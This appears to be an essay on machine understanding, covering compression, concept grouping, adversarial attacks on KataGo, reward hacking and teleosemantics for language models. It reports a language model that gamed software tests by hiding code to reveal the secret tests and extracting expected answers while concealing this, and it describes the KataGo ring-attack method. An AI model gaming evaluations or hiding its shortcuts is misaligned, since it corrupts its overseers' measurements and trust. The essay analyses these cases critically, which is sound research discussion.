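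A model can exploit that pattern without representing anything the photograph shows. Delétang and colleagues had Chinchilla complete the right half of photographs, and its completions were less noisy than gzip's but still incoherent. They generated each row of pixels separately, which would have broken up most objects anyway, so the incoherence is weak evidence about what the model lacked. The compression result is also weak evidence that the model represented what was in the photographs.

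The last row of the table counts Chinchilla as part of the compressed file, because nobody can unpack the file without it. At two bytes for each adjustable number, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than the one gigabyte of Wikipedia it compresses. The model's size matters less with more data. If Chinchilla kept shrinking text to 8.3% of its original size, the total, including the model, would become smaller than the output of LZMA2, a stronger conventional compressor that managed 23.0%, after about 950 gigabytes of text. Another option is to store the training program instead of the trained model, but then the model has to be trained again each time someone packs or unpacks a file.

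Neural networks have since beaten conventional compressors even when the total includes the network's size. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, report that by September 2026 the best entry on a public benchmark shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 97 megabytes, including the program, compared with about 323 megabytes for gzip.

### Why short descriptions need real regularities

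The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression", and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter set up a prize for compressing Wikipedia in the hope of advancing AI. The best argument for their view starts with counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ files that are at least *k* digits shorter. A compressor can therefore shorten fewer than one string in a million by 21 digits or more. If someone chose the compressor before seeing the data and it saves thousands of digits, luck is not a plausible explanation, so the data must contain regularities that the compressor exploits.

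Counting the compressor's own size also rules out memorisation. Let *L*(*M*) be the length of a model and *L*(*D*|*M*) the length of the data once the model has helped to encode it. The model compresses the data *D* only if

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*) < *L*(*D*)

Block's machine fails this test badly because of the size of its table. Compression therefore answers a doubt that ordinary test scores leave open.

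Hutter's work adds a result about an ideal predictor, which combines the predictions of every possible program and gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Because of these weights, its total code length can exceed that of any *n*-bit program by at most *n* bits. If a program of a million bits captured everything about the world that affects what people write, the ideal predictor would need at most a million bits more than someone who had that program from the start, no matter how much text they both compressed. No computer could calculate the ideal predictor's predictions, but the result gives a reason to expect better compressors to come closer to the rules behind the data.

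In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) retell an example from Ilya Sutskever, a leading developer of language models. To predict the culprit's name at the end of a detective story, a model has to follow the facts, lies and motives in the plot. This is persuasive about the name, but a model could compress novels very well without ever identifying the culprit, because the name hardly affects the size of the file. With ten equally likely suspects, identifying the culprit saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A 500-kilobyte novel compressed at Chinchilla's Wikipedia rate takes up about 330,000 bits, so the saving would be about one part in 100,000.

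Sutskever's defenders can reply that a model learns the easy patterns first, so further compression must come increasingly from harder ones, such as plots. That is plausible, but it implies that the number of bits needed to encode particular words is better evidence of understanding than the size of the whole compressed file.

### Kepler and the stenographer

Queloz and Beckmann compare two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets' positions. Kepler found laws that let him work out the positions from a few measurements for each planet. A stenographer could instead rewrite the records in shorthand, with brief signs for recurring terms. Both methods shorten the records, but only Kepler's helps anyone understand the planets.

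Kepler's laws help to predict new data, such as where Venus will be next month, whereas the shorthand only helps with other documents in the same notation. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression always involves sensitivity to some structure, and that we should ask what has that structure. On their account, a system understands a subject if it has an internal model of the subject's structure that helps it predict and compress. They call compression the "representational shadow" of such a model.

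This account is better than Chaitin's slogan, though it implies that gzip has a very shallow understanding of how strings repeat. A compressor that only matches repeated strings can still appear to understand what a document is about. Hurwitz and colleagues describe a method for sorting documents by topic that measures how much smaller two documents become when compressed together. It works with gzip because related documents share strings. Language models compress text far better than gzip but give unpredictable results with this method, perhaps because two documents joined together are unlike anything in their training data.

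A shorter set of rules can be less useful than a longer one. Logicians can replace "and", "or", "not" and the other logical connectives with a single one, written ↑, that means "not both". But "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and everyday reasoning takes much longer to write down. Queloz and Beckmann use this example to show why the length of the rules and the length of the data both have to count. They add that finding this connective taught logicians something about logic itself, so structure in a notation can be worth understanding too.

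Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, warn that compression can produce "compact fictions". They argue that a compressor which relies on an unstable correlation needs extra bits when conditions change, which suggests a way to detect it. Suppose a clue points to the right one of two answers 90% of the time, and a predictor always gives that answer a probability of 0.9. The predictor needs about 0.47 bits per answer on average, compared with 1 bit for guessing. If the clue later becomes right only 10% of the time, the predictor needs about 3 bits per answer, more than guessing would need.

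This test is the compression equivalent of removing Clever Hans's cue. It can distinguish Kepler's method from the stenographer's without looking inside either one, but the investigator has to find the right change. The network trained on orbits showed its weakness only when researchers gave it new tasks.

### Robins, penguins and the limits of a grouping score

A system could also compress well by discarding distinctions that people care about. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this by comparing more than 40 language models with people. The human data came from classic psychology experiments from the 1970s and covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. Participants also rated how typical each item was of its category (a robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin).

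Shani and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort each model's vectors for the items into groups. They then scored how well these groups matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the best layer of each model, the score was about 0.55.

The models did worse on typicality. If a model represents typicality as people do, its vector for "bird" should be closer to its vector for "robin" than to its vector for "penguin". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Word2Vec, a much simpler program from 2013 that also learned from text, scored between 0.35 and 0.44. Text evidently contains information about typicality, so the low scores don't show that a model can't learn it from text. Newer models may store it in a form that comparing vectors doesn't detect,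 and the researchers didn't ask the models which birds are typical.

The study's main claim is that models favour compression while people keep finer distinctions. To test it, Shani and colleagues gave each way of grouping the items a score, with lower scores being better:

*score* = *complexity* + *distortion*

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group gives about which item it is. If 32 items form four groups of eight, complexity is log₂ 32 − log₂ 8 = 2 bits. If 29 of them form one group and the other three are each in a group of their own, complexity is about 0.6 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The groups that k-means found in the models' vectors always scored better than the human categories.

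But this comparison was heavily biased against the human categories. The k-means program reduces the squared distances within groups as far as it can, and the distortion term measures those same distances. Categories that people had formed for other reasons were almost certain to do worse on that term, whatever the models had learned. The score also measures how neatly words fall into groups, not how well a model compresses text. It did not correlate significantly with results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but that comparison included only 13 models.

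Other research suggests that human categories are efficient after all. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) found that colour names in many languages strike a nearly optimal balance between a simple vocabulary and accurate communication. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the analysis to household containers and animals. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) reports that some language models can develop human-like categories through the same principle, while others end up with simpler ones. The contrast between models that compress and people who preserve meaning therefore seems overstated.

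### Swapping every label

A compressor might capture exactly the right structure and still leave open what its symbols refer to. Suppose someone goes through a library and replaces every "kettle" with "iceberg" and every "iceberg" with "kettle". Let π be this swap, or any other one-to-one relabelling, and let *P* be a predictor for the original text. We can then define a predictor *P*′ for the new text:

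*P*′(π(*x*ₙ) | π(*x*₁), …, π(*x*ₙ₋₁)) = *P*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

*P*′ gives each relabelled symbol the probability that *P* gave the original, so each relabelled symbol takes as many bits as the original and the two compressed files have the same length. Counting the size of the model doesn't distinguish the two texts either, because a language model starts training with arbitrary numbers for its tokens and could learn the relabelled text as easily as the original.

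An English speaker in the relabelled library would read that icebergs whistle when they boil, but people who call kettles "icebergs" would find nothing odd in this. The file is equally short whichever meaning the word has, so we can't work out what "iceberg" refers to from the file's length.

Defenders of machine meaning can reply that a word's relations to other words reveal the relabelling. In the relabelled library, "iceberg" appears near "boil" and "spout", as "kettle" does in English. *P*′ would also compress ordinary English worse than *P* does, because it would assign too high a probability to icebergs boiling. Even "left" and "right" aren't interchangeable, since most people are right-handed and their writing reflects it. This good reply supports the view that a concept's role gives it much of its meaning. Relations among words may leave very few ways to match the words of one text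 with those of another.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1981 that relations among words still don't fix what the words refer to. For example, we can pair the kettle with an iceberg, then let "kettle" refer to the iceberg and "hot" apply to anything whose partner is hot. "The kettle is hot" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before, because the iceberg's partner is the kettle. If we reinterpret every other word in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value. Every predictor's code length also stays the same, because the words in the library haven't changed.

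The mathematician Max Newman raised a related problem in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough objects has any structure we like if we can choose the relations freely. We can pair each object with a point in the structure and call two objects "related" whenever their points are. So the claim that a neural network's internal states share a structure with the world is almost empty unless we say which relations in the world have to match. The Othello experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided in advance that the states had to match the discs on the board, then showed that changing the states changed the network's moves.

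The usual answer to Putnam is that causes determine what a word refers to. Kettles, not icebergs, led people to write "kettle". Putnam objected that we could reinterpret the word "cause" too. His critics replied that causation itself determines reference, whether or not anyone has a word for it. That reply is convincing, but it implies that compression alone cannot be enough for understanding, because the causal history of a text is not part of its code length.

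Giving the system a camera doesn't change this if we look only at file sizes. We could relabel the pixel values too, and the combined file of words and pictures would compress just as well. The camera helps because light from a real kettle reaches it. Similarly, Kepler's laws would have compressed Brahe's records just as well if a clerk had swapped the names "Venus" and "Mars" on every page. But the positions listed under "Mars" would still have been positions of Venus, because Brahe was watching Venus when he recorded them.

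## Game-playing programs: control in pursuit of a reward set by designers

When a system with a camera can also act, its actions change what the camera records next. If it keeps getting good results, the case that it grasps its situation looks stronger than it would for a system that only receives images. Game-playing programs are among the best-studied systems that act on what they observe. Their standard of success is unusually clear because a designer defines it as a number.

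### How a program learns from reward

Many of these programs use reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning by trial and error. At each step the program receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. It then receives a new state and a number called the reward. In the board game Go, the state is the arrangement of stones, an action is placing a stone or passing, and the reward could be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end.

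The program's policy is its rule for picking actions in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return *G*, which is the total reward with later rewards counting for less:

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward at the first step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a point received at the tenth step counts for 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

The designer decides what the state includes, which actions are possible, when a game ends, the value of the discount factor γ and what earns reward. Small changes to these choices can greatly change which strategy is best. For example, if a program in a maze gains a point at every step instead of losing one, its best strategy changes from finding the exit quickly to never leaving.

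### Learning to lose

Reversing the sign of the reward shows most clearly what the designer contributes. Suppose a program has tried three moves in the same position, each in 100 games.

| Move | Games won | Average reward (win = 1, loss = −1) | Average reward with the sign flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 20 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The program learns to play A with the usual reward and C with the flipped one. The same holds for whole policies, since the policy that maximises the expected value of −*G* minimises that of *G*. The learning algorithm needs no changes, because nothing in it is specific to winning.

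*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that something like this happened by accident at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues were training a language model on people's ratings when a bug flipped the sign of the reward. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon produced nothing else.

A program that learns to lose may need as much skill as one that learns to win. Losing at Go to someone who wants to win is easy, but if the program practises against a copy of itself, both sides are rewarded for losing. It then has to predict captures to avoid making them. Two programs with opposite rewards could therefore track the same features of the board. They would differ in whether a capture counted as a success, which the designer would have decided by choosing the sign of the reward.

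### Beating KataGo with a ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses both to search possible continuations before it moves. Training adjusts the move probabilities towards the moves that the search ranked highest, and the estimate towards the game's actual result.

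In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo. The opponents trained against a fixed copy of the program and could use its network when planning their moves.

The first adversary took advantage of how the designers had defined a win. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones cannot survive. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed instead of removing them, the adversary passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

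The researchers trained a second adversary against the patched program, which found a weakness in how KataGo judges the board. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how the adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. The adversary then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside, and KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

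This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. Even with 10 million steps, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games, and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes him as a strong amateur, well short of a professional. Other players have since used the method to beat several other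 leading programs.

### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each program.

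| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions (December 2023 version) | A trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
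| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences still made the programs harder to beat. The attacker with the long ring, for instance, won only 4% of games when the defended program used 4,096 search steps. Training against a known attack also worked well and took little computing power. But each new variation succeeded, usually after the attacker had used a small fraction of the computing power used to build the program.

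Those tests ended in May 2024, and KataGo has kept training since, so its resistance may have changed. In ordinary play it is still stronger than any human. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but he had a two-stone advantage in every game. He won the deciding game by securing territory, so his victory is little evidence of whether the ring attack still works. Shin said he wasn't confident that he could beat KataGo consistently, even with two stones.

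### A missing concept or a blind spot?

Tseng and colleagues write that these programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". Their best evidence is that the defences worked poorly against new attacks. The rings differ in size, position and contents, but a person recognises the same trick each time and can defend against every version about equally well. A program that had learned the general idea of a ring of stones under attack should have been able to defend against new versions after so many examples.

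On the other hand, KataGo judges most groups of stones very well, which it could hardly do without tracking what makes a group safe. Its developer has suggested that the network learned a local method for telling whether a group will survive, and that this method fails on larger groups. For example, if the method passed a count of free points from stone to stone, it might count the same points repeatedly when the stones form a ring. KataGo would then be miscalculating something it normally gets right. The developer thought convolutional networks might be the cause, but the vision transformer had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that practises only against itself faces opponents with the same weaknesses.

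Wang and colleagues also found a hint that the fault is localised. They compared KataGo's activations in two positions that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few groups differed sharply at layer 26. Training against the attack changed those same groups. This is only a correlation, and an edit like those made to the Othello network would be better evidence.

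People have blind spots too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look different in length, even to someone who knows the trick. But a person can measure the lines. KataGo's nearest equivalent to measuring is search, which helps but was not enough even at 10 million steps. A person who loses to a ring once will also watch for it next time, whereas the copy of KataGo in these experiments could not learn between games. The comparison is unfair to KataGo in one way, because its opponent had practised against a fixed copy of it. No human champion has ever faced an opponent with that advantage, and such an opponent might well find weaknesses in a human champion too.

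"Blind spot" is therefore the better description, though the flaw is not trivial. KataGo has a working understanding of capture, but it applies to fewer positions than an amateur's does, and KataGo's mistakes cluster in the positions it doesn't cover. This pattern is what we would expect from what Freeborn calls fractured understanding. The flaw went unnoticed through years of superhuman results because ordinary opponents hardly ever create those positions.

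### Points without the race

KataGo's mistake with the rings made it lose games that its training rewarded it for winning. In other cases, a program gets a lot of reward without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, hitting them repeatedly. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

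The program received the screen and the score, but nobody had told it that the game was a race, so its circling doesn't show that it misunderstood the race. Circling was the right answer by the only standard anyone had given it. Someone who saw only the final scores would have taken the program for an excellent racer.

Something similar can happen when a system has been told what the task is. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model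 hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

If METR counts these attempts as failures, as it normally does, the estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours. If it leaves them out, the estimate is 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. All three calculations use the same model behavior, so the estimates differ only because of what counts as the task. A run that passes the hidden tests gets the same mark whether the model was trying to write a working program or just to pass them.

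The language model's behaviour is a worse result for its designers than the boat's, but it may better support the claim that machines understand. METR also observed the model concealing misbehaviour and reasoning about the test environment. A system that conceals a shortcut is probably tracking, in some way, what its testers would object to. METR's score was not the reward used to train the model, so the model can't have learned to cheat from that score, though similar shortcuts may have been rewarded in training. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though the findings are unfavourable to the company.

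### Does reward hacking come from having no motives?

The usual explanation of reward hacking is that designers reward something that is easy to measure, which turns out to differ from what they want. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, thinks there is a deeper cause, which is that these systems have no motivation of their own. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A living thing is not driven only by fixed goals. Its behaviour also grows out of the constant random activity of its own parts, which its structure channels without suppressing. Kiefer describes this as maximising entropy, a measure of how varied or uncertain a system's states are, under constraints.
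2. A digital computer has to suppress such activity, because random changes in its circuits would corrupt the program. What a simulated agent does therefore depends entirely on its reward or cost function and on the code that interprets it.
3. The value of that function has "no intrinsic valence". Whether a high number attracts or repels the agent depends on the surrounding code.
4. So the agent has no grounds for passing up any action that improves the number. A cleaning robot that gets its reward when it registers no mess may as well switch off its camera.

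Kiefer accepts that people do something similar when they take drugs for pleasure. But he regards addiction as a pathology in people, who can have other reasons to stop, while a system that learns purely from reward has none. He expects reward hacking to get worse as such systems become more capable.

The sign flip supports the third step. The program pursues the number 0.6 only because the algorithm increases whatever number it receives, and a programmer could have written it to decrease that number instead.

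The rest of the argument is less convincing. People and animals have all the inner activity that Kiefer asks for, yet he admits that they chase short-term reward everywhere, so lacking it can't be the whole explanation. The mismatch between measure and aim explains the boat's circling without appeal to physics, and this explanation can be tested. If designers reward progress around the course, the circling should stop on the same computer. Kiefer replies that better measures don't reach the root of the problem, and he says the same of rewards based on a system's internal needs. But he offers no experiment in which a machine with the physical randomness he has in mind hacks its reward less than a digital one. His notion of agency is also so broad that it includes fire, and he grants that by his standard plankton are "deeply aligned" with human beings. It is hard to see how a property that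 people share with plankton would stop a cleaning robot from hacking its reward.

The fourth step also has a gap, because reward shapes a policy during training but the finished policy can run without it. If someone disconnected the score from the boat game, the trained program would keep circling the lagoon, provided it based its actions on the picture on the screen. It would be odd to say that it was pursuing a number that no longer existed, so if it pursues anything, it pursues the targets.

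### Whether reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues are much more optimistic about reward, proposing in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. To get enough food, a squirrel has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and outwit other squirrels. This one goal requires perception, memory and social skill, so the squirrel doesn't need a separate goal for each. Silver and colleagues suggest that even a very simple reward might be enough. In a rich enough world, an agent that earned a point for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides and tools, and how to persuade people to help.

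Silver and colleagues contradict Kiefer less than they seem to, because they are explaining where abilities come from. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles could know everything about tides and still have no stake in the pebbles. If Silver and colleagues are right, a reward chosen by someone else doesn't prevent an agent from tracking the world. KataGo is a good example, since it started from random play and became stronger than any human player.

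KataGo is also a good test of whether reward is enough. Its reward for winning did not teach it to see that rings were in danger, because its opponents in self-play rarely exploited the mistake. Silver and colleagues could answer that the environment was too narrow, and that more varied opponents would have taught it. The defence experiments partly support this answer, since KataGo learned to beat every attack it practised against, but it did not learn to beat the next one. The thesis becomes very difficult to test if its defenders can blame every failure on too little experience or too narrow an environment.

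In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks whether such a system has goals at all, a question Silver and colleagues leave aside. He compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the right answers. An image classifier's label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, and its training improves each answer separately. A reinforcement learner's actions do affect its later inputs, and its training favours actions that lead to better results over a whole series of steps. For example, a Go program may give up some stones now if that lets it control more of the board later. Butlin thinks this difference makes the reinforcement learner an agent, whose outputs serve as means to an end.

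*Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) argues that a system which uses a model of its environment to search ahead can act for reasons, in a sense worth taking seriously. KataGo seems to be such a system. It considers a move, works out what might follow and rejects the move if the results look bad. When it fails to save a ring of stones, its wrong estimate of what will follow helps explain the move.

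Butlin's argument gives good reason to think that a goal can belong to a system even if someone else put it there. Parents and teachers give children many of their goals, and the goals are still the children's own. So KataGo can still have a goal even though the sign flip shows that it could as easily have had the opposite one.

Having a goal is still not enough for significance, because a system can aim at something without benefiting from getting it. In one test by Wang and colleagues, KataGo lost 973 of 1,000 games, and its network stayed the same after every defeat. Losing was bad by the standard KataGo's designers had chosen, but it did not deprive KataGo of anything it needed. Defeats changed the network only during training, so if KataGo has a goal, it is because of that training.

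## The frog and the fly: can a history of selection or training give states meaning?

Whatever goal KataGo has comes from its training. Some philosophers think that a history of this kind can also give a system's states content, so that they are right or wrong about something whether or not an observer reads them that way. They first developed the idea for living things, and the case they argue about most is the frog. A frog flicks out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. This usually catches a fly, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet, and most people would call that a mistake, though it is hard to say what makes it one.

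### Why a correlation is never wrong

Suppose a state in the frog's brain sets off the snap. The simplest theory is that the state is about whatever causes it. Flies cause it, so it is about flies. But the pellet caused it too, so it is also about pellets, and the frog has correctly detected something that is a fly or a pellet. On this theory the frog can never be mistaken, because anything that causes the state is part of what the state is about.

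In a human example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If thoughts of cats are about whatever causes them, this thought was about cats or crumpled paper, and so it was true.

A stricter relation does no better. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state *R* indicates a condition *C* if, given suitable background conditions,

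P(*C* | *R*) = 1

A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as it never rings otherwise. If squirrels started ringing doorbells because the bells were made of nuts, a ring would no longer indicate a visitor. But it wouldn't wrongly indicate one, because nothing can indicate what isn't there. Since representations can be wrong, Dretske concluded that representing something takes more than indicating it.

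### What a heart is for

A biological function sets a standard that an organ can fail to meet. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but hearts exist today because the pumping, not the noise, helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. On the most common account, that makes pumping the heart's function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we say it is failing.

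Teleosemantics is the view that content depends on functions of this kind. Roughly, if natural selection favoured a state because it responded to a certain thing, the state is about that thing, and it misrepresents when it occurs without it. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Dretske all published versions in the 1980s. Jerry Fodor also devised one but soon rejected the idea and became one of its most persistent critics.

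### Fly, food, or something small and dark?

In Dretske's version, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The state had to be reliable while it was acquiring that function, but it can go wrong later. He saw a difficulty in some ocean bacteria that oxygen kills. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, which in their waters also takes them down into mud without oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The frog's state has the same problem, since in its ancestors' ponds it indicated both flies and small, dark, moving things.

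Dretske required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, so that its state could not be about a fixed list of signals. But this requirement rules out error in inborn detectors, and he later stopped requiring it for content in general.

Millikan looks at the system that uses the state, which in the frog is the one that catches prey. That system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so she concludes that the state means there is frog food. *Teleosemantics* (2016) treats monkeys' alarm calls similarly, in that the behaviour of the monkeys that respond to a call determines what the call is about. One advantage of Millikan's theory is that a state can have meaning without being reliable. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover. The slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, as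 long as diving was useful often enough.

Karen Neander looks instead at what the frog's visual system can detect. The system doesn't respond to nutrition, so natural selection can't have favoured it for that. Selection did favour it for responding to small, dark, moving things, which Neander takes the state to be about. She deals with Dretske's difficulty by arguing that the frog's eye responds to light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round, so the state is about the object rather than the light.

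| Philosopher | What the frog's state is about | Is snapping at a lead pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Not settled by his theory | Not settled |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |

The leading defenders of teleosemantics disagree about whether the frog made the mistake that the theory was supposed to explain. Neander's theory does allow for other errors. A frog with damage to part of its brain will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs, which are neither small nor dark and are not food.

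The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, about which Millikan's and Neander's theories disagree. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means that there are no snorf here, whereas on Neander's it means red. If someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will run towards it, which is easier to explain if they are looking for red.

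Millikan and Neander could agree on every fact about the kimu's evolution and still disagree about the content, which suggests that the history alone does not determine it. Fodor pressed this objection and added that if content depends on how we choose to describe a function, it depends on us. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to answer him, reports a consensus that none is convincing, and then offers another. Papineau and Daniel Dennett reply that a frog's state may have no precise content. This is a reasonable answer, because even imprecise content is not whatever an observer likes. For example, responding to the experimenter's hand is an error on both Millikan's reading and Neander's.

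### Functions that come from learning

Natural selection did not shape a language model's states as it shaped a frog's. But many teleosemantic theories also allow functions that arise within an individual's lifetime. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Papineau appeals to learning and Dretske to conditioning. Justin Garson argues that selection could include any process that keeps some variants and drops others, even if the variants don't reproduce. This would include processes that keep some connections between nerve cells and drop others.

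Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory is important for AI because it lets learning alone supply the history that content needs. Suppose a young bird eats a striped caterpillar and gets sick. A connection in its brain between seeing stripes and turning away grows stronger, and it lasts because turning away keeps the bird from getting sick again. The connection can have a function even if none of the bird's ancestors met such a caterpillar. Shea also requires that the system use the information a state carries. Smoke carries information about fire, but it represents fire for an animal only if the animal uses that information, for instance to decide which way to run.

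Training a neural network also keeps some changes and drops others, depending on whether they improve its performance. If learning can give a bird's states functions, there is no obvious reason training could not do the same for a network's states.

### The vector grounding argument

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything in themselves. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same question about the vectors in a language model. They note that connecting a word to a stored picture doesn't answer it, because that only links one representation to another, and the picture has to be about something too. Their own answer applies teleosemantics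 to the model. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions, and the argument built on them runs as follows:

1. An internal state is about something in the world if it has a suitable causal connection to that thing, through which it carries information about it, and a history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.
2. A language model's states carry information about the world, by way of the people who wrote its training text.
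3. Training gives some of these states the function of carrying that information.
4. So some of a language model's states are about the world.

Critics have attacked the first premise for trying to explain meaning through causes and functions at all. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that any theory of grounding only gives us more descriptions, and that language "cannot produce grounding itself". But a theory can be true without producing what it explains, just as a theory of digestion can be true without digesting anything. A more serious worry is that teleosemantics works best for things like food and predators. Language models produce a great deal of text about democracy and unicorns, but nobody has explained in detail how a history of selection could give anyone either concept, and no creature has ever had the chance to detect a unicorn.

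The second premise is easier to defend. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat language models as connected to the world through other people in the same way. They also cite studies that found information about the world in models trained on text. In one, researchers could predict cities' map coordinates from the models' internal states better than chance. In another, researchers gave GPT-3 a few colour names with the numbers that computers use to display them, and it then did well at giving the numbers for other colours.

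But people who learn about uranium from a book have seen and touched other things, while a model trained only on text has learned everything from other people's words. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this difference is substantial. It doesn't refute the second premise, because information can pass along a chain of any length. Whether the model's states have the function of carrying that information depends on the third premise.

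### What next-token training selects for

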